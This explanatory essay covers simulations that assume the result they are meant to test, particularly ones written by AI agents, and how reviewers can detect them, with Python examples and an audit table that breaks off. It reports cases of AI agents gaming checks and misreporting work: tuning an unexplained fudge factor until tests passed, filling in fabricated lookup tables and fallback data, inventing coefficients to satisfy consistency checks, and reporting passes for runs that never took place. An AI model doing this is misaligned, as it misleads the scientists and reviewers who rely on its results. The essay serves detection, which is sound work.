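# AI-written simulations that assume the result they are meant to test, and how reviewers can detect them

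## What a simulation can and cannot test

A computer simulation is a program that calculates, usually step by step, how a mathematical model of a system behaves. Scientists first used simulations in meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War. They now use them in almost every quantitative field, often because the real system is too remote, dangerous or expensive to experiment on. AI agents, which are programs built around a language model, now write and run simulations and report the results with little human help.

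Some simulations assume the result they are supposed to test. For instance, a simulation of a quantum gate may start from the state that a perfect gate would have produced and then confirm that the state is perfect. In a circular simulation like this, the assumption fixes the output, so the checks cannot fail even when the claim is false. The fault is older than AI. Applied mathematicians have long used the term "inverse crime" for the similar fault of using the same model to generate test data and to analyse them.

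### The parts of a simulation study

The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) describes a toy problem in which someone wants to know how long a bowling ball takes to fall 100 metres. The only tower available is 60 metres high, so they have to use a computer model to predict the time.

The study begins with a claim under test, which is the statement about the world or a device that the simulation is meant to support. Here the claim might be that the ball lands after about 4.5 seconds. The generating process is the physical, chemical or statistical process that would produce the output if the claim were true. For the ball, that process is gravity pulling a heavy object down through air.

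The model is a mathematical description of that process. The council's version includes only a constant acceleration g, which gives a fall time of t = √(2h/g) from height h. If g is 9.81 metres per second squared and h is 100 metres, t is 4.5 seconds. Few research models have such a neat solution, so programmers usually write a discrete model, one made of separate steps, states or grid points. For each hundredth of a second of the fall, the program adds a little to the ball's speed and moves the ball down accordingly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) points out, a program like this only approximates the original equations.

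The run ends in an output state. For the ball, this is a time and a speed at ground level; in other studies it is a quantum state, a field, a dataset or a count. The author then applies tests, called downstream checks, to the output state. A check may be a threshold, a comparison with theory or a conservation law, such as whether the ball's energy at the bottom equals its energy at the top. Finally, the author writes a report that translates the numbers into statements about the world. Parker (2020), in *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation*, counts that translation as part of the simulation procedure, along with choosing the starting conditions and launching the runs.

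### Verification and validation

Engineers test a simulation in two ways. Verification checks whether the program solves its equations correctly, and validation checks whether those equations are right for the real system and the intended use. According to *verification and validation*, a page from the engineering simulation body NAFEMS, validation needs controlled comparisons with good experimental or field data.

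An analyst can verify the falling-ball program by comparing its step-by-step answer with √(2h/g), but validating it requires dropping a real ball. In the council's example, the experimenters initially know only that g lies between 8 and 12, so the 100-metre fall could take anywhere from 4.1 to 5.0 seconds. They narrow the range with timed drops from 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres. They then predict the time for a 60-metre drop, which they had held back, and the measured time matches. The council still warns that confidence in the 100-metre figure remains hard to quantify.

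Some philosophers doubt that verification and validation can be separated so cleanly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Eric Winsberg's argument that modellers often pick equations partly because a computer can handle them, and sometimes pick them so that numerical errors cancel. Nobody can then say that the equations are right on their own. The objection is fair, but the distinction is still useful here because a circular simulation can pass verification. The program may solve its equations to twelve decimal places and conserve energy throughout, even though the programmer built the expected result into those equations.

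### When a passed check is evidence

Parker works with a simple account of evidence: a fact is a good indication of a hypothesis if the fact is likely when the hypothesis is true and unlikely when it is false. An unusual set of symptoms points to a disease because people with the disease tend to have them and other people do not. For a downstream check, the same comparison becomes a ratio:

P(pass | claim true) / P(pass | claim false)

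The top line is the probability that the check passes if the claim is true, and the bottom line is the same probability if the claim is false. A pass is evidence for the claim only when the ratio is above 1. By Bayes' theorem, a reviewer who sees a pass should multiply her earlier odds on the claim by the ratio. Suppose she began at even odds, and the check passes 95 per cent of the time when the claim is true and 5 per cent when it is false. The ratio is 19, so after a pass she should put the odds at 19 to 1, a probability of 95 per cent.

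Suppose the programmer fixes the output state at s*, the state that the claim predicts. The check depends only on the output state, and s* passes it, so the check passes with probability 1 whether the claim is true or false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and a reviewer who began at even odds stays there. Further checks on s* do not change her odds, because they were also bound to pass. Adding random noise does not help either. If the noisy state passes 97 per cent of the time whether or not the claim is true, the ratio is 0.97/0.97, which is still 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* explains that only the relative size of the two probabilities matters.

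In an ordinary study, the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of passing the check if the claim is false, is hard to calculate. A claim can be false in many ways, each with its own chance of passing, and some statisticians refuse to average over them. A circular simulation doesn't have this difficulty because the chance of passing is the same for every way the claim could be false.

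The classical school of statistics rejects the likelihood ratio as a measure of evidence, and so does the philosopher Deborah Mayo in *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014). But Mayo's own standard, the severe test, leads to the same conclusion about circular simulations. In Parker's adaptation of the standard to simulation, a program severely tests a hypothesis only if it would have been unlikely to give the same result were the hypothesis false. A circular simulation fails this test because it assumes the result.

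A more troubling objection is that every simulation's output follows from what the programmer put in. Parker accepts that simulation models contain no information about the world beyond what is already implicit in their assumptions. This raises the question of why they are not all circular.

One of her examples suggests an answer. An astrophysicist wants to explain why the icy bodies beyond Neptune tend to have a certain orbital parameter, f, close to zero. She suspects the pull of an undiscovered planet. She programs Newtonian gravity, adds a hypothetical planet, releases test bodies from a few dozen different starting conditions and looks at where f ends up. Her equations already implied the result, but she did not know it and could not have worked it out by hand, and they might have implied something else. She also has independent evidence for the equations from the observed motions of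 planets and other masses in the solar system, so the runs could have counted against her explanation.

She can check for this risk with a negative control and a perturbation test. A negative control is a run with the claimed effect removed. Here she leaves out the extra planet, and a working check must then fail. In a perturbation test, she changes an input that should matter, such as the planet's mass, and sees whether the check's result changes. If she had instead started every body at f = 0 and written code that held it there, the check would have passed with or without the planet, whatever its mass.

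### Harmless and circular idealisation

Every model leaves something out, and a deliberate simplification that omits or perfects some feature of the real system is called an idealisation. The falling-ball model, for example, omits air. The National Research Council remarks that this hardly matters for a bowling ball but would matter for a basketball, and rough figures support this. With air of ordinary density and a drag coefficient of 0.5 for both, a 6.8-kilogram bowling ball takes about 4.6 seconds to fall 100 metres and a 0.62-kilogram basketball about 6.2 seconds, compared with 4.5 seconds in a vacuum. The difference for the bowling ball is about the size of the timing error in the council's example.

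The airless model's prediction of the basketball's fall time is off by 1.7 seconds. Ignoring air is a bad idealisation here, but not yet a circular one, because timing the fall with a stopwatch would immediately reveal the error.

Suppose instead that the claim under test is that air makes no noticeable difference to how long a ball takes to fall. The author runs the airless program, finds that its output agrees with √(2h/g) to many decimal places, and reports that the claim holds. The same check would have passed for a basketball or a feather. The program gave a sound prediction for the bowling ball, but it cannot test a claim about the effect of air, because it leaves air out.

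In philosophy of science, Parker (2020) argues in *Model Evaluation* that a model is good or bad only relative to a purpose. Her extreme example is a climate model with a "slab" ocean, which has no internal movement of water. Such a model cannot show how ocean dynamics will change as greenhouse gases build up. Using it to support the claim that currents will stay the same would be circular, but the missing currents may do little harm to a claim about something else.

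She also notes that modellers sometimes omit a process because they want to know what it contributes, so leaving out the subject of the claim is not always a fault. Comparing a run without air to a run with air is a good way to measure what air does. But it is circular to do only the airless run and then report as a finding that air has no effect. A reviewer therefore can't identify circularity from the code alone, and also needs to know what the author is claiming.

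### What the simulation has to mimic

In *Simulated Data in Empirical Science*, Lehtinen and Raerinne (2023) use the data-generating process to examine what a model must keep if it may leave out nearly anything. They borrow the term from statistics and widen it to cover everything responsible for producing a body of data about a real system, including the instruments, the measurements and the methods of collection. A simulation has a counterpart in its code, the simulated data-generating process. How closely the two must match depends on the study.

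Lehtinen and Raerinne distinguish four things that a simulation may be built to mimic: a single system, several specific systems, part of a data-generating process, or just an existing dataset. Florenz Plassmann and Nicolaus Tideman did the last of these to study how often various voting rules go wrong. The failures are rare and they had records of only a few thousand elections, so they generated a million artificial ones with the same statistical profile. They did not model how voters come to prefer one candidate to another, so the artificial elections can support claims about voting rules but provide no evidence about how voters think.

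Scientists are sometimes right to write the answer into the code. In 2008 a group of climate sceptics reported a discrepancy between the temperature predictions of climate models and satellite data. Benjamin Santer and colleagues suspected the statistical estimator behind the finding. They generated artificial data designed to contain no such discrepancy, and the estimator detected one anyway. Similarly, the ecologist Atte Moilanen programmed artificial animal populations with known rates of migration and extinction, and used them to compare two methods of estimating such rates.

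Lehtinen and Raerinne call the known quantity in these studies a benchmark. Neither study is circular, because both test a claim about a research tool, and the tool could have given the wrong answer. Lehtinen and Raerinne warn, however, that a tool may look robust when it is not if the artificial systems are too similar. Santer's artificial data also could not serve as evidence about the climate itself, because he had built the absence of a discrepancy into them.

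A simulation has to mimic the part of the generating process that determines whether the claim it tests is true. Its author may simplify or invent the rest. The most blatant violation is to replace that part with an oracle function, which is code that returns the right answer from stored knowledge instead of computing it.

### What an AI agent hands over

An AI agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that lets the model run commands, edit files and search the web. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026, *Into the Unknown*) gave nine agents a published paper, its code and data, and a follow-up direction from a scientist, usually one of the paper's authors. Each agent had to return a new paper, the code behind it and the logs of its runs. The run record consists of the code, logs and output files, but not the report the agent writes about them.

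About half of the fifteen problems were exploratory, such as finding how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. Lee and colleagues note that in such cases the agent must work out which experiment would answer the question before running it. The same agent then writes the model, chooses many of the checks and drafts the conclusion. It also cannot run physical experiments, because the benchmark includes only problems that an agent can pursue in code alone, so any validation has to rely on data that other people have already collected.

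*Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of the same submissions, describes the benchmark's integrity test as covering, among other things, whether the reported values trace to recorded outputs and whether the described method matches the code. Agreement between a claim and what the code does is called faithfulness, and reviewers are right to insist on it. But a circular simulation can pass both checks. For example, a program might leave out air resistance and output 4.5 seconds. The log records 4.5 seconds, and the paper reports that figure and openly states that the simulation neglects air resistance. Every number traces to a recorded output and the method matches the code, but the paper's conclusion that air makes no difference is unsupported because the simulation never included air.

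## A worked example: a quantum gate assumed to be perfect

This constructed example is small enough to check by hand. An engineer has a two-qubit chip and wants to know whether a 50-nanosecond pulse will perform a controlled-Z gate, a standard operation in quantum computing. She asks an AI agent to simulate the pulse. The claim under test is that the pulse performs the gate with a fidelity of at least 0.9. The agent could write any of four short programs and report a pass, but only one uses any information about the pulse.

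### The gate and its fidelity

A qubit is a physical system that can be in either of two basic states, |0⟩ and |1⟩, or in a combination of them. Each basic state has an amplitude, a complex number whose squared magnitude is the probability of finding the qubit in that state. Two qubits have four basic states, |00⟩, |01⟩, |10⟩ and |11⟩, and so four amplitudes. In the example, each qubit starts in |+⟩, an equal combination of |0⟩ and |1⟩, so the joint state is |++⟩, and all four of its amplitudes are ½.

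During the pulse the qubits interact with strength g. The interaction turns the amplitude of |11⟩ around in the complex plane and leaves the other three alone. After a time t the angle of the turn, called the phase, is φ = gt, and the state is

½(|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + e^(iφ)|11⟩)

A controlled-Z gate needs φ = π, a half turn that changes the sign of the last amplitude. The target state is therefore ½(|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ − |11⟩). If g is 2π × 10 million radians per second, the half turn takes 50 nanoseconds.

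Each qubit starts in |+⟩, so the starting state is not entangled. The target state is entangled, which means that specifying a state for each qubit does not fully describe it.

Fidelity measures how close two quantum states are. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if a measurement can always tell them apart. To calculate it here, multiply the matching amplitudes of the two states, add up the products and square the size of the total. The total is (3 − e^(iφ))/4, so the fidelity is

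F = |3 − e^(iφ)|²/16 = (5 − 3 cos φ)/8

A perfect half turn gives a fidelity of 1. With no pulse, the fidelity is still 0.25, because three of the four amplitudes already match the target.

### Four programs for one claim

All four programs need the starting state, the target state and a way to calculate fidelity. In Python, with the amplitudes as a list, these are:

```python
start  = np.array([1, 1, 1,  1]) / 2
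target = np.array([1, 1, 1, -1]) / 2

def fidelity(state):
    return abs(np.vdot(target, state))**2
```

The crudest program copies the target into the output state:

```python
state = target
```

The fidelity of the target with itself is 1, so the check passes. A second program applies the gate as a matrix:

```python
CZ = np.diag([1, 1, 1, -1])
state = CZ @ start
```

This discrete, single-step model looks more like a simulation, since it has a starting state, an operation and an outcome. But the −1 in the matrix is the half turn that the pulse was supposed to produce. The program applies it whatever the pulse does, so the fidelity is again 1.

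A third program adds noise. The programmer types in a quality parameter V and mixes the target with a completely random state:

```python
V = 0.96
rho = V * np.outer(target, target) + (1 - V) * np.eye(4) / 4
F = target @ rho @ target
```

The program only converts V = 0.96 into a fidelity of 0.97, though this result may seem more believable than 1. A completely random state of two qubits has a fidelity of ¼ with any target, so F = V + (1 − V)/4 = (1 + 3V)/4. Any reader can reverse the conversion with V = (4F − 1)/3.

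The last program calculates the phase from the strength and duration of the pulse:

```python
phi = g * t
state = np.diag([1, 1, 1, np.exp(1j * phi)]) @ start
```

It differs from the ideal-gate program in one number, the last entry of the matrix. That entry now results from the interaction and equals −1 only if the pulse has the right length. The table gives the fidelity each program reports for four pulses.

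| Pulse length | Phase φ | Target copied, or ideal gate applied | Quality typed in (V = 0.96) | State evolved from g and t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ns | π | 1 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 40 ns | 0.8π | 1 | 0.97 | 0.928 |
| 25 ns | 0.5π | 1 | 0.97 | 0.625 |
| no pulse | 0 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.25 |

In the bottom row, nothing has happened to the qubits, but three of the four programs still report a pass. The time-evolution program reports a pass only if the pulse lasts between about 38 and 62 nanoseconds, or a multiple of 100 nanoseconds longer, because the extra time adds only full turns.

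One line can make the time-evolution program circular too. Suppose the agent doesn't know how long the pulse lasts and writes `t = np.pi / g`. The phase is then π for every value of g. If the real coupling is 20 per cent weaker than the engineer believes, her 50-nanosecond pulse produces a phase of 0.8π and a fidelity of 0.928, but the program still outputs 1. To test the claim, the agent has to take g from a measurement on the chip and t from the actual pulse settings.

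Even then, a pass doesn't show that the chip is good enough, because the program leaves out noise, stray couplings and errors in preparing |++⟩, any of which could pull the real fidelity below 0.9. The program can still detect a pulse of the wrong length.

### The claims that each program can support

None of the four programs is wrong in itself. Copying the target is a sensible way to test the fidelity function, which should return 1 for a perfect state. If it returns 0.5, the function has a bug.

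The ideal-gate program can test whether a sequence of gates is right. Suppose the programmer forgets to put the second qubit into |+⟩ and leaves it in |0⟩. The controlled-Z gate then has no effect, because the qubits are never both in |1⟩, and the fidelity comes out at 0.5, which exposes the mistake in the design. Quantum algorithm developers often use ideal gates this way to check whether an algorithm would work on a machine that carried out every instruction. The result doesn't show whether a particular device can do so.

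Typing in a value for V is reasonable when the question is how much random noise a later step can tolerate. For example, the state meets a fidelity threshold of 0.9 as long as V is at least 0.867. Typing in V becomes circular when a report presents 0.97 as the chip's predicted fidelity, because the calculation used no information about the chip.

### Adding more checks

A careful agent might run several checks. A common one is the CHSH test, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. Two people each hold one of the qubits and choose between two measurements. They combine the four resulting correlations into a single number, which cannot exceed 2 if each qubit carries its own fixed answers. Entangled qubits can reach 2√2, or about 2.83. For the state in the example, the best choice of measurements gives 2√(1 + sin²(φ/2)).

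The agent could also test a correlation specific to the target state. In that state, if one person tests whether her qubit is in |+⟩ and the other tests whether his is in |0⟩, their answers always agree. If agreement counts as 1 and disagreement as −1, the average for the evolved state is sin²(φ/2). Finally, the agent could confirm that the four probabilities add up to 1.

| State | Fidelity | Highest CHSH value | Average agreement | Total probability |
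|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target copied, or ideal gate applied | 1 | 2.828 | 1 | 1 |
| Evolved, 50 ns | 1 | 2.828 | 1 | 1 |
| Evolved, 40 ns | 0.928 | 2.760 | 0.905 | 1 |
| Evolved, 25 ns | 0.625 | 2.449 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Evolved, no pulse | 0.25 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

A report on the copied state could now list four perfect scores, but all four would be perfect whether or not the pulse works, so they are no evidence that it does. The result from the program with the typed-in V is no evidence either, because its highest CHSH value is 2√2 × V, or 2.715, for every pulse.

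Some checks are not useful even when the simulation evolves the state. The total probability is 1 in every row of the table, including the one with no pulse, because the interaction cannot change it. The CHSH value is above 2 even for a 25-nanosecond pulse, which completes only half the required turn, so a value above 2 is good evidence of entanglement but poor evidence that the gate is accurate.

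Extra checks are informative when the model includes more than one possible fault. A pulse that is too short and one that is noisy can both give a fidelity of 0.928, but the highest CHSH value is 2.76 for the short pulse and 2.56 for the noisy one. An engineer who had both the fidelity and the CHSH value could tell which fault was present.

An actual AI-written simulation also relied on uninformative checks. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, had to adapt a method for simulating quantum dynamics to chips on which only neighbouring qubits interact. It wrote a reference calculation and found that the answer had converged, with an error of about 6 parts in 10 trillion, and that energy was conserved. Later it discovered a mistake in the physical model and wrote that both checks had been "blind to a constant coefficient error". If a coefficient is wrong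 throughout, the calculation still converges as the time steps shrink, but to the wrong answer, and a wrong model can conserve its own energy perfectly. The agent fixed the mistake, but only after it had declared the calculation sound based on these two checks.

### Letting the state form

Published simulations often do what the time-evolution program does, but on a larger scale. *1D Cluster State Generation On Superconducting Hardware* (Sharma, 2025) simulates the formation of a cluster state, a chain of qubits in which each neighbouring pair has in effect gone through a controlled-Z gate. The two-qubit target above is the smallest cluster state.

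Sharma did not put the gate in as a matrix. He started four qubits in |0⟩ and let them evolve under the equations for a row of superconducting circuits with coupling strength g. Each neighbouring pair evolves according to

I + (e^(−igt) − 1)P

where I leaves the state unchanged and P picks out the one joint state that acquires a phase. When gt = π, this becomes I − 2P, which is a controlled-Z gate apart from a relabelling of the basic states. The matrix that the ideal-gate program assumes is here the outcome of the evolution at particular moments.

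Without noise, the fidelity came close to 100 per cent whenever gt was an odd multiple of π, and it would have been lower at other times. By the same calculation as before, a phase that falls 20 per cent short reduces the fidelity of a four-qubit chain to 0.73, compared with 0.93 for a single pair. But Sharma had already worked out on paper when the peaks should occur, so finding them at those times is mainly evidence that the code is right, which is also how he reads it.

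The runs with noise are more informative. Sharma included energy loss, with a characteristic time of 263 microseconds, and loss of phase, with a characteristic time of 177 microseconds. Either process alone left the first fidelity peak above 90 per cent, but together they reduced it to about 85 per cent. At the fourth peak, fidelity was about 80 per cent with energy loss alone and about 70 per cent with loss of phase alone.

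V is another name for the final quality of the state. These two times are better inputs because experimenters can measure them separately, without running the gate, and the program then has to calculate their effect on the state.

The 85 per cent figure is still probably too optimistic for the hardware in the model. Sharma took the two times from IBM's transmon qubits, but his equations describe charge qubits, an older design more sensitive to electrical noise. The figure also depends on g, because a weaker coupling slows the gate and gives noise more time to act. These are ordinary validation problems that better measurements could correct.

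### Idealising the measurement

A simulation may also contain a perfect state for a good reason. In *Fast and Parallel High-Rate STAR Architecture for Megaquop Quantum Simulation*, Ismail, Kornjača and colleagues (2026) designed an error-corrected quantum computer made of neutral atoms. It relies on resource states, which it prepares in advance and then consumes to rotate qubits by small angles. They needed to know how accurately the computer could prepare these states.

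The simulation modeled the preparation step by step, with probability p of a random error at each operation. It then compared the resulting state with a second state, assumed to be perfect, to estimate the error. On a quick reading, this resembles the copied target because the program uses a perfect state to calculate the error.

But the perfect state here is the comparison state, which is part of the measuring apparatus. If it were noisy, its errors would only mix with the ones Ismail and colleagues wanted to measure. The claim is about the resource state, which still goes through a noisy preparation and can come out badly, so the results vary with the noise. For small angles θ, they found that the error of the finished rotation is about 3.1 × θ × p, where p is the error rate. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent and an angle of 0.01 radians, that is about 3 in 100,000, and doubling p would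 double it.

If the program had instead used a perfect resource state and a noisy comparison state, it would have measured only the quality of the comparison state. The perfect comparison state would also be a mistake if the claim were that a laboratory could certify resource states by this method, because a laboratory's equipment is imperfect and its comparison state would be noisy too.

The same study idealises another measurement. Atoms sometimes escape from the machine, and the simulation discards a run as soon as this happens, although real equipment may not detect the loss until the end. Ismail and colleagues argue that the delay makes no difference because they discard every run with a missing atom in either case, so they keep the same runs. The argument works as long as the equipment eventually detects every loss, an assumption they also state.

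### Near misses in AI-written quantum work

The first ten of the 64 runs that Lee and colleagues audited contain no documented case of a quantum simulation that assumed its output state. Three of the ten, all by Claude Opus 4.8, are on quantum problems. Each comes close to assuming its output state in a different way, but Lee and colleagues do not describe any of them as circular.

The closest task concerns waves in a plasma. An earlier quantum model represented the waves as a single flipped spin travelling along a chain of spins. The agent had to add an interaction between neighbouring spins and test whether the model then reproduced nonlinear effects, which depend on several spins being flipped at once. The task required evidence that the interaction moved the system into states with several flipped spins.

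The agent measured how much of the state had two or more flipped spins and found 16.5 per cent. As a negative control, it ran the model with the interaction switched off and got the same figure. The equations conserve the number of flipped spins, so all of this weight had been there from the start. The agent noted that the weight was "present and conserved" and had not been transferred, and later corrected the wording of its conclusions.

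Without the control run, the paper could have presented a feature of the starting state as an effect of the interaction. The instructions made this more likely because they still required a demonstration that the interaction transfers the system into multi-flip states, even though the scientist who reviewed the task had corrected two passages that said it does. Any starting state with two flipped spins would have seemed to meet that requirement.

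In the same comparison, the agent also tracked a small disturbance, whose growth did depend on the interaction. The disturbance went from 1.70 to 1.6 with the interaction off and from 1.70 to 20.4 with it on. This is evidence that the interaction has an effect in the model, but not yet that the effect matches a real plasma.

The task instructions also explicitly banned hard-coded outputs that bypass the evolution of the quantum state. Whoever wrote them evidently thought an agent might do what the copying program does.

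In the second near miss, the agent replaced part of a process with its ideal result. Its task was to improve a quantum algorithm for equations that describe systems losing energy. The algorithm combines many separate weighted evolutions, and the task required a circuit to produce the weights. The agent designed the circuit's settings separately, but its main simulation used the exact weights instead of the circuit's output. The agent stated this in the paper, and added that errors in the weights therefore did not affect the measured accuracy.

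This resembles the ideal-gate program. The runs can show how accurate the algorithm is with perfect weights, but not how accurate the full circuit would be. The difference may matter, because the agent's separate calculation reproduced the weights with a maximum error of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, while the best of its main runs had a relative error of 4 × 10⁻⁵ in the final answer. The two figures measure different things, so they do not prove that the full circuit would be less accurate. The agent would have had to simulate the full circuit to find out.

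The third is the run with the coefficient error. The agent was supposed to test its new method on four problems and two chip layouts. For two of the problems, it skipped the runs on one layout and copied the entries from a baseline method, arguing that the results had to be identical. It had some grounds for this, since the new method had needed no extra operations on that layout for the other two problems. It also recorded the substitution in its log.

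Even so, the agent's table gives an overhead of exactly 1.00 for runs that never took place. Its completeness check looked only for results from the other layout but reported a pass for both. The copied entries may well be correct, but they cannot test the argument that produced them.

None of the ten runs deals with the benchmark's problem about how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate. An agent could easily misuse a typed-in V there by lowering it until the output failed and reporting a precise threshold, without having modelled the hardware.

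## How the assumed answer gets into the code

An assumed answer can enter a simulation at any point from the starting values to the final check. The eight entry points below follow the order in which a program runs, and the falling-ball example from the first section can illustrate all of them.

Suppose a simulation is meant to test whether a basketball dropped from 100 metres stops speeding up before it lands. Air resistance grows with speed until it balances gravity, at about 21 metres per second for a basketball. The ball passes the test if its speed rises by less than 1 per cent over the last 10 metres. In a program that calculates drag properly, the basketball's speed rises by about 0.3 per cent, so it passes. A bowling ball fails because its speed rises by nearly 5 per cent over the same distance, and it lands at about 41 metres per second. Most of the faulty programs below would pass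 the bowling ball too.

### Starting values and data

The simplest way to assume the answer is to start with it:

```python
speed = steady_speed(ball)    # a dropped ball should start at 0
```

The rest of the program may be correct, but each ball starts at the speed where gravity and drag balance, so it never speeds up and the check always passes. Copying the target state in the gate example was the same fault. Reviewers can see it in the first line of output, where the check passes before the program has calculated anything. Starting at the steady speed is harmless if the programmer only wants to know whether the drag code keeps a ball at that speed.

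An agent can also skip the fall and draw its data from the hypothesis:

```python
rises = rng.normal(0.003, 0.001, size=50)    # fifty "drops"
passed = rises.mean() < 0.01
```

The program generates fifty random numbers scattered around a rise of 0.3 per cent. The scatter looks realistic and the average has a small error bar, but the program never simulates a fall. A reviewer can see that the random-number generator uses the expected result as its mean and that nothing in the code depends on the ball's mass or size.

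Synthetic data are useful when the claim is about a method of analysis. *Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines* (2026) describes a system that writes code for studies of cause and effect and tests it on synthetic datasets, some with a planted effect and some with none. The system checks whether the analysis recovers the planted effect and whether the diagnostics detect deliberate violations of the method's assumptions. An analysis that found an effect in every dataset would fail. Even this test can mislead if the same model generates the data and analyses them, as in the inverse crime.

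### The calculation

An oracle function replaces the costly part of a program with stored answers:

```python
SPEEDS = {"basketball": (20.9, 21.0), "bowling ball": (39.1, 40.9)}
def last_ten_metres(ball): return SPEEDS[ball]
```

A lookup table is harder to catch by swapping the balls, because it has a plausible entry for each and the bowling ball fails as expected. But the numbers come from whoever filled in the table. The function can't return a result for a tennis ball, runs almost instantly, and gives the same result whatever the time step.

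In *From FAIR to AWARE*, Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026) catalogue 28 incidents from four AI systems that their group built for Earth science. During early development, they found invented lookup tables and made-up climate records behind results that the systems presented with high confidence. The systems cited real datasets for these results, but the numbers did not come from them. The incidents are illustrations and can't be used to estimate how common such problems are.

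A formula can put the assumed answer into the code just as a table can. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to reproduce published physics papers from scratch. One task required simulating interacting quantum particles with the density-matrix renormalisation group method. The agent wrote much of the simulation, but its figure scripts did not use it and instead plotted exponential decay curves with the decay constants typed in. Several figures were wrong by orders of magnitude, which the graders could see because they had reference data. Without that data, the figures would have seemed to support a claim that the plotted quantity decays exponentially, although the agent had assumed it.

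Sometimes the program does solve an equation, but a simpler one whose solution the programmer already knows:

```python
speed += (21.0 - speed) * dt    # instead of (g - drag(speed)) * dt
```

Every solution of this equation approaches 21 metres per second, whatever the ball, because the equation contains the expected answer as a constant and no longer includes gravity or mass.

Using a simpler equation does not always make a simulation circular. In another of Qiu and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to calculate the structure of atomic nuclei with equations in which the particles shape the force field they move in, but it used a fixed field instead. The total binding energies and sizes of the nuclei were reasonably accurate, but the energies of individual particles were off by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, against a tolerance of 0.5 million. The substitution was wrong but not circular,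 because the comparison could reveal the error, and did. Using the same program to show that the particles' effect on the field doesn't matter would have been circular.

In *vibe physics*, Schwartz describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation of the debris from particle collisions. The model replaced a formula from the draft paper with a simpler product of two factors. When one factor equals 1, the product always equals the other factor, so the simplification guaranteed that the two would match, and the match didn't test the physics.

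An agent can also keep the right equation and adjust a parameter until the expected value comes out:

```python
drag = min(grid, key=lambda d: abs(landing_speed(ball, d) - 21.0))
```

With a wide enough grid, the search will find a drag coefficient that makes even a bowling ball land at 21 metres per second. If the agent then deletes the search, the code contains the coefficient with no record of where it came from.

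*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes such a constant, which Nguyen found while supervising a Claude agent that was writing a program to predict how galaxies cluster. The tests compared nine output curves with those of an established program. Seven passed and two were off by 1 to 2 per cent. The agent put a multiplier, α, in front of one term, tried values between 0 and 1, and found that 0.27 brought all nine errors below 1 per cent. The test suite then passed, and the agent committed the change. The project had a written rule against fudge factors, but the agent treated α as a free parameter in an existing formula.

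Nguyen asked what α corresponded to in the theory, and the agent confirmed that it had no counterpart there. The error was in a damping term that should have varied with direction. Correcting three lines made all nine curves pass without a tuned number.

The test suite used the same cosmological parameters as the search, so once the search had succeeded, the tests were bound to pass and could not expose the fudge factor. This is still a milder case than the bowling ball, because the search could have failed. One number can nearly always be fitted to one target, but there might have been no value of α that brought nine curves within tolerance.

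### Failed steps and corrections

Many programs supply a default when a step fails:

```python
speeds = simulate(ball) or [21.0] * 100    # if simulate() returns nothing
```

If the simulation fails, this program returns the assumed speed as a default, so a reviewer can't tell from the code alone whether the author reported a simulated result or the default. The log may record the failure, and a hundred identical speeds should make a reviewer suspicious. A default with random noise added would be harder to notice.

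Kuznetsov and colleagues found that after failed downloads, agents filled variables named as if they held climate-model output with random numbers. The group's code checker now stops any program with that pattern. They have also banned synthetic fallbacks, so a tool that cannot reach its data has to return an explicit failure that names what is missing.

How errors reach an agent may also affect whether it fabricates results. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) tested two small language models on coding tasks that required data they had no permission to access, so any result file they wrote had to be fabricated. One model wrote such a file in two of six runs and the other in three of six. When an added software layer changed how errors reached them, the models reported the access problem in all twelve runs and wrote no result files. The samples are tiny and the models much weaker than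 current ones, but the comparison suggests that some fabricated fallbacks can be prevented without a better model.

Corrections can be circular too. Here the program has no air resistance at all:

```python
speed = min(speed + g * dt, 21.0)
```

The simulated ball accelerates as if in a vacuum until it reaches 21 metres per second, where the code caps its speed. The code would give the same result for a bowling ball or a feather. The ball's speed increases by exactly zero over the last 10 metres, whereas a simulation that calculated air resistance would show a small increase.

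In quantum simulations, the assumed answer usually gets in through renormalising, which means rescaling the amplitudes after each step so that the probabilities add up to 1. Programmers often do this legitimately, to remove rounding errors, but the reasoning becomes circular if the report then cites a total probability of 1 as evidence that the method conserves probability. The size of each correction would be evidence, so careful programmers record it before rescaling.

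Schwartz found a similar problem in a plot. He had asked for a band showing three sources of uncertainty. Claude dropped one as too large, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother, so the neat, narrow band was not evidence that the calculation was precise.

### The pass criterion

The last entry point is the check itself, when the program calculates the expected value from the same settings as the run:

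```python
expected = steady_speed(config)
passed = abs(run(config)["speed"] - expected) < 0.2
```

If the drag coefficient in the settings is ten times too large, the simulated ball lands at about 6.6 metres per second. The expected speed is calculated from the same coefficient, so it is also 6.6 and the check passes. This is a good verification test, and it becomes circular only when a report presents the pass as evidence about a real basketball. A reviewer can trace where the expected value came from, and should look for a measurement or at least a separate calculation.

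Schwartz encountered a similar problem in written work. When he asked Claude to verify its formulas, it produced documents with coefficients it had invented to satisfy the consistency condition they were supposed to test.

A check may also test nothing. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a case from an AI agent system in daily use, not a scientific simulation. The code for 67 automatic checks was in a field that the checking program did not read, so the program ran an empty string for each check and recorded a pass. This went on for months, until someone sabotaged the system to test a new check and the check still passed.

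### An audit of 30 machine-learning reproductions

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, built the ABE-Ralph framework to catch agents that take shortcuts of this kind when reproducing published research. They used it to reproduce 30 well-known methods from 12 areas of machine learning, and sorted the faults into five classes. A run could have several faults, so the counts overlap.

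| Class | What goes wrong | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method integrity collapse | The agent omits or replaces the core method or comparison | 5 | An image generator's speed claim, without a run of the slower method |
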